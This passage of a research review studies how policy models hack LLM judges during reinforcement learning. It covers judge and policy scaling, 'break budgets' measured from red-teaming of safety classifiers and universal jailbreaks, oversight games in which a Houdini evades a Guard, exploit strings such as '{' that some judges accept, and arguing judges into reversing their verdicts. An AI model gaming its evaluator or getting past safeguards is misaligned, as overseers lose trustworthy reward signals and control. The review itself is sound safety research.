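The 3B Qwen judge (about three billion parameters) initially accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and later about 86%. That is a rise of about 60 points out of a possible 73.5, so the fraction was roughly 0.8. In the table, onset is the step at which the fraction reached 0.3, and the plateau is its average over steps 101 to 150.

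| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Onset (step) | Plateau | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
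| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 61% → 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 61% → 47% |

Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose more than four points above its starting level in any pair. The judges' acceptance rates rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded them. For example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers at the start and 91% at step 150.

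Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent, ordinary solutions. In one accepted by the 7B judge, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Of 220 such answers that Wang sorted, 127 had the wrong plan for solving the problem and 54 had an arithmetic slip. Slips were about as common under the 7B judge as under the 1.5B one, so the larger judge still missed some easy mistakes.

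Accuracy on the training problems rose at first in 11 pairs, but this was misleading because it was measured on randomly sampled answers. Training had mostly moved those samples closer to the answer the policy was already most likely to give. With the 3B judge, the larger policy's sampled answers were 23 points more accurate by step 50, but its most likely answers improved by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

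As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was caused by flaws in the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its runs show how easily it can fool a judge, but it might not have learned much from a perfect judge either.

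### Judge quality or the capability gap

Wang defines the capability gap as

gap = ln(AUC ÷ (1 − AUC)) − ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

where accuracy is the policy's before training. If the gap sets the pace, a judge with a bigger lead over its policy should last at least as long as one with a smaller lead. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to check this, and both contradicted it:

| Judge and policy | Gap | Onset (step) | Plateau |
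|---|---|---|---|
| 3B judge, 0.5B policy | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 1.5B judge, 0.5B policy | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 3B judge, 1.5B policy | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |

The difference between the first two rows remains when training is measured by how far the policy has moved from its starting point instead of by steps. The smaller policy reached the onset after moving 5 to 7 nats and the larger one after 13 to 16, though Wang measured this in only two of the larger policy's four runs.

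These comparisons also give some evidence about what happens when both models grow. From the first row to the second, the policy triples in size and the judge more than doubles, so the judge's relative size advantage shrinks. The larger judge still lasts longer and ends up less badly fooled. The last two rows show the same pattern. This favours the hopeful view, although the models are tiny by current standards.

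Across all 12 pairs, the plateau's correlation with the judge's AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. Neither AUC nor the gap had a clear relationship with the onset.

However, 12 pairs are too few to show that the judge matters and the gap doesn't. With only two policies, the gap is a rescaled AUC minus one of two constants, so the gap and the AUC rise and fall together. The interval for the difference between their correlations with the plateau runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Many pairs also share a judge or a policy, so these intervals understate the true uncertainty.

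The pair with a judge smaller than its policy is inconclusive. The 0.6B judge was about as capable as the policy, solving 58.5% of the problems to the policy's 61%. The policy fooled this judge about as fast and as thoroughly as it fooled the 1.5B one, but in both cases the effect levelled off so close to the maximum that neither judge could have done much worse.

Judge size is a useful guide only within a model family. The larger judge had a lower plateau in all three families, but the plateaus of the 7B and 8B judges were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The 7B OLMo judge did slightly worse than the 3B Qwen judge. *HARVE* (2026) found a similar spread when it tested whether eight reward models preferred a good response to one written to exploit them. A 20B model did worse on most types of exploit than other models of 3B and 8B. That test involved no optimization, so it did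 not measure onset.

The effect of policy size under the same judge depended on the threshold Wang used. With the 7B judge, both policies reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at about the same time. The larger policy seemed twice as fast to reach 0.5, at about step 90 instead of 190. But 0.5 is just above where both policies levelled off, so random fluctuations largely decided when a run crossed it, and three of the smaller policy's four runs never did.

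### Oversight as a contest

The idea that the gap decides the outcome has a more developed form. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which is typically the less capable player, and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

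A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11.

These ratings describe skill at one game. Engels and colleagues relate them to general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. Their model has three stages. Below some minimum ability, a player is hopeless and small improvements don't help. Above it, skill rises in a straight line. Eventually, more ability makes no difference, as in tic-tac-toe between two perfect players. They checked this shape on a simple counting game and then fitted curves to four games that resemble oversight:

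| Game | What the Guard does | Guard's skill as ability rises | Houdini's skill as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after two models argue | Rises | Roughly constant |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Rises slightly | Rises faster than the Guard's |
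| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI's escape in a role-play | Rises | Roughly constant |

The slopes determine how the win rate changes when both sides improve. Suppose both gain 400 points of general ability, and each point adds 1 to the Guard's rating but only 0.5 to Houdini's. The Guard gains 200 points on Houdini, so it wins 76% of games that used to be even. If the slopes are swapped, it wins 24%. The gap in general ability determines the win rate by itself only when the slopes are equal.

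So Wang's result conflicts with this model less than it first appears to. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable Houdini did no better, and the outcome depended on the Guard. Wang suspects the same pattern for judges. Even in Backdoor Code, the game most worrying for oversight, smarter models were more likely to produce working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues are more pessimistic about overseeing much stronger systems. They calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed, where each model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks the next if the first check succeeds. With the best number of links and a final system 400 points above the first Guard, the whole chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate figure is poor, since a judge who guesses gets half of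 all debates right.

The two studies also measure different things. Engels and colleagues prompted their models to deceive and didn't train any Houdini against a Guard, while Wang's policies had thousands of chances to learn what a judge accepts. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. Wang's results therefore count against the claim that a bigger lead always makes a judge last longer, but they don't show whether judges fail quickly once a policy has overtaken them.

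Kenton and colleagues used a judge weaker than its policy, and the policy hacked it faster when they restricted the judge's reasoning and replies. But these limits both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap between judge and policy, so either change could explain the faster hacking.

### Size effects in other experiments

The table adds the size comparisons from the other experiments.

| Study | What grew | Effect |
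|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model, 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Less overoptimization |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward model, 0.6B to 4B | The gain still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data |
| Liu and colleagues | Judge without reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | Gold score generally peaked higher and fell later, but severe hacking at every size |
| Raychev and colleagues | Judge, 0.6B to 14B | Higher peak, though less regularly when the judge reasoned |
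| Zhou | Judge grading the same answers, 4B to 14B | Share of wrong answers accepted after training fell from 91% to 77% |
| Wang | Judge, 1B to 8B | Lower plateau within each family |
| Gao and colleagues | Policy, 1.2B to 6B | Peak at almost the same KL divergence |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Policy, 7B to 32B | Higher panel score, but a similar rise in exploitation |
| Raychev and colleagues | Policy, 0.6B to 8B | Higher peak, which came sooner when the judge reasoned |
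| Wang | Policy, 0.5B to 1.5B | No consistent effect on onset |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Policy that is also its own reward model, 1B to 6.9B | The smallest began to decline almost at once |

Larger judges helped in every experiment that compared their effect on policies. They raised the peak, delayed the decline or lowered the plateau, but hacking still occurred, even with the largest judges Liu and Wang tested.

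The effect of a larger policy is less clear. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained 14B and 32B policies on the medical questions against their weak judge. At both sizes, exploitation of the judge, measured as the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, rose about as much as it had for the 7B policy. But the panel's score for the 32B policy was highest at its last checkpoint, step 400, while the scores for the smaller policies peaked at steps 250 and 200.

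In the creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, larger policies peaked sooner. With a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run, while the 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. The 8B policy still reached the highest peak. The medical results may differ because a larger model has more medical knowledge and so has more honest ways to satisfy a medical rubric, whereas the writing policies may have run out of improvements that their judge could recognise.

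Peak scores alone can't show whether a judge is harder to fool. Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to their results for judges that answer immediately. In that fit, doubling the judge's size raised the policy's peak scores by about 136 rating points, and doubling the policy's size raised them by about 176. The gain from a larger policy probably reflects better writing. The fit covers only a few combinations of sizes and doesn't account for how far quality fell after the peak.

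### Evidence near the frontier

None of these experiments trains a frontier model against judges of several sizes. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest because its policy is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, but it used only one judge model, and the developer hasn't disclosed the size of either model.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives a broad set of frontier models tasks that involve tools and records the exploits they use. The models differ in much more than size, so their exploit rates can't replace a size experiment, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from them. It cites rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant of the same model with additional reinforcement learning, so the additional training alone apparently raised the rate more than twentyfold.

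A comparison at frontier scale would need at least three judges from one family, a policy as capable as the largest of them, and a gold measure that doesn't depend on an even stronger model. Developers may have run something like this internally, since they choose judges for their own training runs.

### Why a later onset isn't survival

A larger judge often delays hacking, and a run that stops before hacking starts makes the judge look safe. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied what determines the delay. They used judges that compare an answer with a reference, some of which accept an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". A 1.5B policy rarely writes such answers, so they first trained it on examples of 14 of these patterns. Then they trained it with GRPO against seven judges.

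They predicted the onset from a pattern's exposure, which is the number of rewards it can expect to earn per training step at the start:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

A pattern's exposure is the average number of responses per step in which it gets past the judge. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge half the time has an exposure of 2.56. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a pattern, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs. The number of steps before exploitation began was close to inversely proportional to exposure, and patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then.

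Suppose exploitation begins once a trick has earned 400 rewards, and the trick earns four per step. Exploitation would then begin at step 100, ignoring the rise in the rate as training reinforces the trick. With a better judge that accepts the trick a tenth as often, it would begin at step 1,000, so a 300-step experiment would reveal the flaw in only the first judge even though both have it. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps when they left out the seeded examples. They put the rate without those examples below 0.03 rewards per step, even with a judge that accepts every pattern. At that rate, 400 rewards would take more than 13,000 steps.

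Delaying exploitation can also prevent it, though. Under GRPO's group scoring, a trick spreads on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's responses as a whole. A trick that the judge accepts 30% of the time will spread if the policy's responses to a problem usually pass 10% of the time, but it will die out if they pass 60% of the time. In the experiment, the policy exploited judges only on problems that it initially solved once or twice in eight attempts. On problems that it solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never spread.

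This also suggests why onset and plateau may follow different trends. Early on, a trick spreads only if the policy writes it often and the judge accepts it. Once one trick fills most of the responses, only a trick that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, as happened in several runs. The later stage therefore depends more on the judge, which fits the closer link between judge quality and plateau that Wang found.

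A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict how easily it could be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

### What an extrapolation would need

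The trends in Wang's plateaus are too short to extrapolate reliably. For the 0.5B policy, a straight line through the plateaus for the two largest Qwen judges, plotted against the logarithm of judge size, reaches zero at about 15 billion parameters. The same calculation gives several hundred billion for Llama and more than 100 trillion for OLMo. Even the Qwen estimate looks too optimistic, because the 14B judge in Zhou's audit, from the next Qwen generation, had a fooled fraction of 0.47 although the policy had never trained against it.

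A credible forecast needs more than two or three sizes per family, and it should be made before anyone runs the experiment. Wang tried this by fitting a line to eight pairs and using it to predict new judges' plateaus from the AUC. The prediction was off by 0.02 for the 8B Llama judge and by 0.16 for the 7B OLMo judge. Before further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded the range of steps in which they expected each onset. For the patterns they predicted correctly, all nine onsets fell within the recorded ranges. Both tests used new judges or starting conditions at about the same scale, so neither shows that a prediction holds for models ten times larger.

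Runs must also get longer as judges improve. If the onset for a better judge comes at step 1,000, a plateau measured over steps 101 to 150 provides no evidence about it. Even in Wang's experiment, the policy was still fooling the 3B Llama judge increasingly often between steps 151 and 200.

The tasks should get harder as the policy grows. A larger policy solves more of a fixed set of problems, so the judge looks more robust than it would on the harder tasks developers would use that policy for.

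A smooth trend can also break as models get larger. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one environment, visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, once models could also reason about how to exploit the evaluator. Extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted no hacking. Extrapolation from small policies therefore requires checking whether larger ones exploit the judge in new ways, for example by reading samples of the highest-scoring outputs at each size.

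## How much adversarial effort it takes to break a judge

Another way to test a judge is to have someone attack it and measure the break budget, which is the effort it takes to find an output that the judge accepts and the gold measure rejects. A developer can do this before using the judge in training.

### What a break budget has to specify

A single wrong verdict is usually too easy to obtain to count as breaking a judge. The strongest judge in Wang's experiment, the 7B Qwen model, accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before any training, so about six ordinary wrong answers would be enough to break it by that standard. A more useful definition of breaking a judge is finding a way of writing bad outputs that it accepts on most new prompts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, applied a similar standard to Anthropic's safety filters by looking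 for "universal jailbreaks", which get past a chatbot's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject.

Someone must also confirm that the accepted output is bad. A program marked Wang's answers. A check of 300 answers that the program had marked wrong but the judge had accepted found that 17 were right. Sharma and colleagues received one report that looked like a universal jailbreak, but they traced it to a fault in the surrounding software.

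The budget also depends on whether the attacker can see only the score or also the judge's written reasons, prompt or parameters. Wahi's optimizer needed only a few rounds of rewriting because it could read the verdicts.

Hours are a natural measure of a human attacker's effort, but the number of outputs judged is a better measure for automated attacks. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a typical run submitted 76,800 answers to a judge in about five hours on one GPU.

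Any report of a break budget also needs to include the share of good outputs that the judge rejects, because a judge that rejects everything is impossible to break but useless.

### Why a fixed set of hard cases isn't enough

A judge's failure rate on a fixed test is an average over cases chosen in advance, but an attacker needs only one pattern that works. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent judge, on 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. It accepted one kind on 85% of problems and almost never accepted the others. Its average failure rate was about 6%, but an attacker who tried all 14 kinds would soon find the one that usually works.

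A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. This is an improvement, but researchers had already published these patterns, and the test can't show how long an attacker would need to find a new one.

Safety filters have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues' system refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts with improved classifiers, compared with 14% without them. But an attacker can study the few attempts that still succeed and produce more like them.

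### What a test without a break can prove

Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If each had a probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 1%. For n failed attempts, the limit is roughly 3/n.

The attempts must be independent. If the 300 attempts are small variations on 20 ideas, they may provide little more information than 20 attempts, for which the limit is 14%.

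This limit is little reassurance against an optimizer that makes a billion attempts, because a 1% success rate would give it ten million breaks. To show with the same confidence that the optimizer should expect no more than one break, a tester would need to make about three billion attempts without breaking the judge.

Even that would cover only attempts similar to the tester's. An optimizer uses each score to decide what to try next, so its later attempts may be completely different.

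Attackers who give up also provide evidence about how much effort it takes to break a judge. Statisticians call their results censored, because we know only that a break would have taken more effort than they spent. Suppose ten people attack a judge. Two succeed, after 20 and 30 hours, and the other eight give up after 100 hours each. The group has spent 850 hours for two breaks. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, one break per 425 hours is a better estimate than 25 hours, the average for the two who succeeded.

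### Training as an automated attacker

Reinforcement learning can serve as an automated attacker that sees only the scores. Its budget in judged outputs is

steps × requests per step × outputs per request

In each of Wang's training steps, the judge evaluated 64 answers, eight for each of eight problems. The table shows how long the 0.5B policy took to reach a fooled fraction of 0.5, the point at which the judge accepts half of the wrong answers it would have rejected before training.

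| Judge | Steps | Judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 19 | 1,200 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 1,600 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 | 1,700 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39 | 2,500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 2,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 192 | 12,300 |

The strongest judge lasted about ten times as long as the weakest, but its figure is very uncertain. One of its four runs reached the threshold at step 119, and the other three ended at steps 150, 150 and 250 without reaching it. Wang got 192 by fitting one statistical model to 38 runs with various judges, treating the unfinished runs as censored. If the chance of reaching the threshold were instead the same at every step, one success in the four runs' 669 steps would imply a median of about 460 steps, or 30,000 judged answers.

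The definition of a break matters about as much. If a break means a fooled fraction of 0.3, the budget for the same judge and policy is only 3,200 judged answers.

A determined attacker could probably break these judges with less effort than these figures suggest. Training also rewarded the policy for right answers, whereas an attacker could reward only wrong answers that the judge accepts. But these judges were small and gave verdicts without reasoning, so they may take far less effort to break than the judges that leading developers use.

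Much of the effort to break a judge can go into outputs that never trigger its flaw. Lyu and colleagues built one judge that accepted any answer without a box around it. The policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had scored about 38,400 answers. Only about 300 of those answers had earned a reward through the flaw.

To test what happens after someone fixes a flaw, they also repeated two runs but blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other, which required about 2,600 and 5,100 more judged answers. The policy's earlier training had included examples of all 14 patterns, so it had already seen alternatives. A policy without those examples might have needed much longer.

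### Red-team hours for safety classifiers

The best-documented figures on human effort come from red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system at its developer's request. Anthropic has red-teamed classifiers that block dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the classifiers should allow and block.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a chatbot guarded by an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and no report answered all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. If the chance of success was the same in every hour, such breaks happen at most once per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. But this early version refused many more requests than later ones did.

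*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests at Anthropic. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks found | Queries per attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
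| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that reading the request and response together makes the system more robust. That is plausible, but the number of breaks is small. Even if the first two systems were equally robust, the second would have had two or fewer of their 15 combined breaks about a quarter of the time.

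The reported hours are even less certain. Four attacks on the first system got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the second system did this, and it took 100 hours. Neither figure includes the time spent by people who tried and failed.

In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found one that made it answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. The system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so it didn't achieve this by blocking everything. However, the result is still consistent with a true rate of one successful attack per 570 hours.

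A different group of attackers might also do better. Participants in the official program found no attack of that strength on the two-stage system in the table's last row, but experts outside the program found one, though it took substantial effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to jailbreak them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, a forty-fold increase. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

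AISI attributes most of the variation between systems to how much work developers put into their defences. In a public competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The number of hours a human expert needs to break a system doesn't limit what an automated attack can do. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

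### How far these classifiers resemble judges

Like a judge, a constitutional classifier applies rules in ordinary language to a text and fails when it accepts something the rules forbid. But most of the differences between them suggest that an ordinary judge would be easier to break.

Anthropic trained its classifiers, whereas many judges rely only on a prompt. The training data included simulated attacks and examples of permitted and forbidden text that a language model wrote from the constitution. Sharma and colleagues first tried prompted classifiers, but they say training let them address weaknesses systematically. The final system described by Cunningham and colleagues also reads the guarded model's internal activity, which a judge that sees only the text can't do.

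The classifiers also have a narrower task. Deciding whether a text contains weapons information is probably easier than deciding whether a research report is good.

The attackers also had to obtain useful answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A policy training against a judge doesn't have to produce useful answers, since a useless output can still get the top score.

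The hours therefore aren't estimates for judges. But they suggest that developers can raise a break budget considerably by training against attacks, rather than waiting for a more capable model.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

A tester can also look for weak points without searching for a complete break. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes making controlled changes to an output and checking that the score doesn't change much when only the form changes, though it may when the content does. In the council example, adding headings to the vague summary shouldn't raise its score, but adding the missing dates should. Su's experiment, which raised scores by reformatting responses, used the same principle.

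Akter and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 human-labelled outputs, using two judges and four tasks. Of the outputs it flagged, 74.2% were gaming the judge, and it caught 78.6% of all such outputs. Warning signs appeared before quality fell, and using the method to correct training raised the win rate in human comparisons by 8.3 percentage points.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common gaming is. At these error rates, if 300 of 1,000 outputs game the judge, about 236 flags would be correct and 82 would be false alarms. If only 50 outputs game it, about 39 flags would be correct and 111 would be false alarms. Early in training, a developer should therefore give more weight to a rising number of flags than to any single flag.

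Akter and colleagues also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes from games, robot control and other simulated tasks, and a 54.6% reduction in reward hacking. But these results may not come from the stress test. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives the same three figures for a different method. That method combined six detectors, some of which compared the reward with the true objective. The earlier version has no language-model results, so the overlap doesn't directly affect the later paper's language-model results, but it is a reason for caution until someone repeats the work.

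The stress test shows where a judge is sensitive to the wrong things, but it doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs to exploit that sensitivity.

### Arguing with the judge after its verdict

Some judges are easy to break if the attacker can reply to the verdict. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of chatbot responses. When they repeated the question, only 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When they argued for the response the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed. Claiming that outside experts disagreed changed 74%.

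Of these changes, 64% moved the verdict away from the human preference. The judges reversed a larger share of their wrong verdicts (54%) than of their right ones (45%), but they had more right verdicts to begin with. They also reported high confidence throughout, so their confidence didn't reveal which verdicts would change.

In a second test, which makes the result harder to interpret, Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the arguments supported that verdict. This time, 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the final verdict favored the response being argued for no more often than after a neutral request. If the judges had changed their verdicts after half of the opposing arguments and none of the supporting ones, the final verdict would have favored that response about 75% of the time. The arguments seem to have made verdicts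 less stable more than they moved them toward a particular response, although an attacker could still keep arguing until the verdict changed. In a test with up to three challenges in a row, 27 of 59 verdicts changed at least once, after an average of 1.9 challenges.

In ordinary training, a policy submits its output once and can't reply to the verdict. The weakness matters more when a judge accepts appeals or an AI agent can ask it to reconsider. Both judges in this study are also old by current standards.

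### Whether training would reach the outputs that break a judge

A defender of judges could object that attackers rely on strange text that a policy would never write, and there is evidence for this. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies trained with seeded examples exploited a judge, but a policy trained against the same judge without those examples exploited nothing. Only 5 of that policy's 76,800 answers matched any of the study's 14 patterns. A judge may therefore have a tiny break budget against someone who can submit any text, yet still last through a training run.

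But a policy can find such text if it has seen a few examples. Lyu and colleagues included two patterns in 3% to 3.8% of the examples that the policy learned from before reinforcement learning, and it exploited one of them in all six runs. A developer who trains on other models' outputs could introduce such patterns by accident.

The objection also doesn't apply to the errors that Wang's policies exploited. Those were ordinary wrong solutions, and the policies wrote many of them before training began. The wrong answers that fooled the smallest judge were about as long as the others (an average of 186 tokens versus 183). The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment and the invented approvals in Kenton and colleagues' were stranger, but ordinary training produced both.

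So the objection rules out some attacks but not the failures researchers have already seen in training. A tester could account for this by reporting two budgets, one for attacks that can use any text and one for attacks limited to text that the initial policy writes with at least a stated probability.

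## An experiment that could decide the question

No single study described so far has trained several policies against several judges, run long enough to catch late failures, and had people rate the results along the way. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. The design proposed here combines all three, but nobody has run it.

### What each kind of evidence can refute

| Evidence | What it can refute | What it can't show | Cost |
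|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | That higher scores mean more correct answers | Whether the judge works on tasks without an answer key | About 67 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, for all of Wang's runs |
| Stronger models | That the judge's scores track quality, if the stronger model's scores fall | That quality rose, since both models may miss the same flaws | 7,680 A100-hours for one long run by Liu and colleagues |
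| Human ratings | That people find the outputs better | Flaws that the raters miss | About 375 hours of rating for each pair of judge and policy in this design |
| Attacks on the judge | That the judge has no weakness an attacker can find with a given effort | Whether ordinary training would find the same weakness | From a few GPU-hours to thousands of hours of human work |

Known answers also help check the other gold measures. If human raters or a stronger model start to accept more wrong answers on maths problems, their verdicts on essays deserve less trust too. Every run in the design therefore mixes tasks that have an answer key with tasks that don't.

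### Judges, policies and tasks

The main part of the experiment pairs four judges with three policies and trains each pair three times, which makes 36 runs.

Three of the judges could come from one open model family, such as Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters. The fourth should be at least as good as gpt-oss-120b. That model is a natural choice because the evidence about it conflicts. It stayed accurate in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, but Liu and colleagues found that policies could fool it. Neither study trained a policy directly against it for as long as 1,200 steps.

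The policies could have about 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and come from another family, so that no judge grades text from a closely related model. In three of the 12 pairs, the policy would then be much larger than its judge. Since size is only a rough guide to ability, the experimenters should also measure how many problems from a common set each model solves. They need to repeat this for the policies during training, because a policy can become more capable than its judge, as happened in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

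A judge also has to be accurate enough to provide a useful training signal. Wang admitted a judge only if it had an AUC of at least 0.60 before training, and two small models failed. Each judge should also reason before it scores. Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, one that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens and one for 200, and policies hacked the 43-token judge more severely.

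People who expect judges to survive should write the judges' prompt, and they may refine it on ordinary outputs until training starts. Then nobody can blame a failure on a carelessly written prompt. The judges must follow the same procedure on both kinds of task. Otherwise the prompt's writers could have them solve each maths problem before reading the policy's answer, as Zhou did, and the maths results wouldn't show how a judge handles an essay.

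Half of the tasks have known answers. These include competition maths, programs with hidden tests and questions about long passages. For each policy, the experimenters pick some problems that it initially solves in five to seven of eight attempts and some that it solves in only one or two. The policy can earn reward on the easier problems by solving them correctly. Lyu and colleagues saw policies exploit their judges on the harder kind. Picking problems separately for each policy prevents a judge from looking better only because a stronger policy makes fewer mistakes.

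The other half are open-ended tasks that people can still evaluate with some effort, such as summaries, practical advice and explanations of research. Mixing the two halves may let a trick the policy learns on maths spread to essays. Separate runs would show where a trick started but would double the cost.

Best-of-n needs no training. Each initial policy writes 1,024 outputs for each of 500 test requests, and all four judges score the same outputs, for a total of about 1.5 million outputs and 6.1 million verdicts. The experimenters then check the quality of each judge's top-scoring outputs at several values of n up to 1,024. If a judge fails under best-of-n, the initial policy already writes outputs that the judge overrates. If it fails only under reinforcement learning, training has probably led the policy to outputs that it rarely or never wrote before.

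### Controls

| Control | What it rules out | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key supplies the reward | A training recipe that can't improve the policy | 9 |
| The strongest judge has a planted flaw | An optimizer too weak to find exploits | 6 |
| The policy has already seen known tricks | A judge that survives only because the policy explored too little | 6 |
| No judge learned from the reference panel | Errors that a judge picked up from the reference | None |

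The answer-key control covers all three policies, with three runs each. If accuracy doesn't rise even with a perfect reward, a flat result under a judge can't be attributed to the judge. The control's outcome may be hard to predict. Wang wrote beforehand that it would produce no detectable gain for the larger policy, and was wrong. Wang counted a gain only if its 95% interval lay above zero and every run improved, and the same rule would be reasonable here.

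This control can't cover the open-ended tasks, because people can't rate every output of a training run. A partial substitute is to show the policy the criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their medical rubrics. If the policy then writes better responses, it had room to improve.

The planted-flaw runs follow the method of an experiment by Wang and colleagues. To show how sensitive the design is, the runs should include one flaw that rewards certain words, which policies exploited early in that experiment, and one that rewards self-praise, which policies took much longer to exploit. If a policy exploits the first flaw but not the second, a good result for the unmodified judge rules out only errors that are easy to find.

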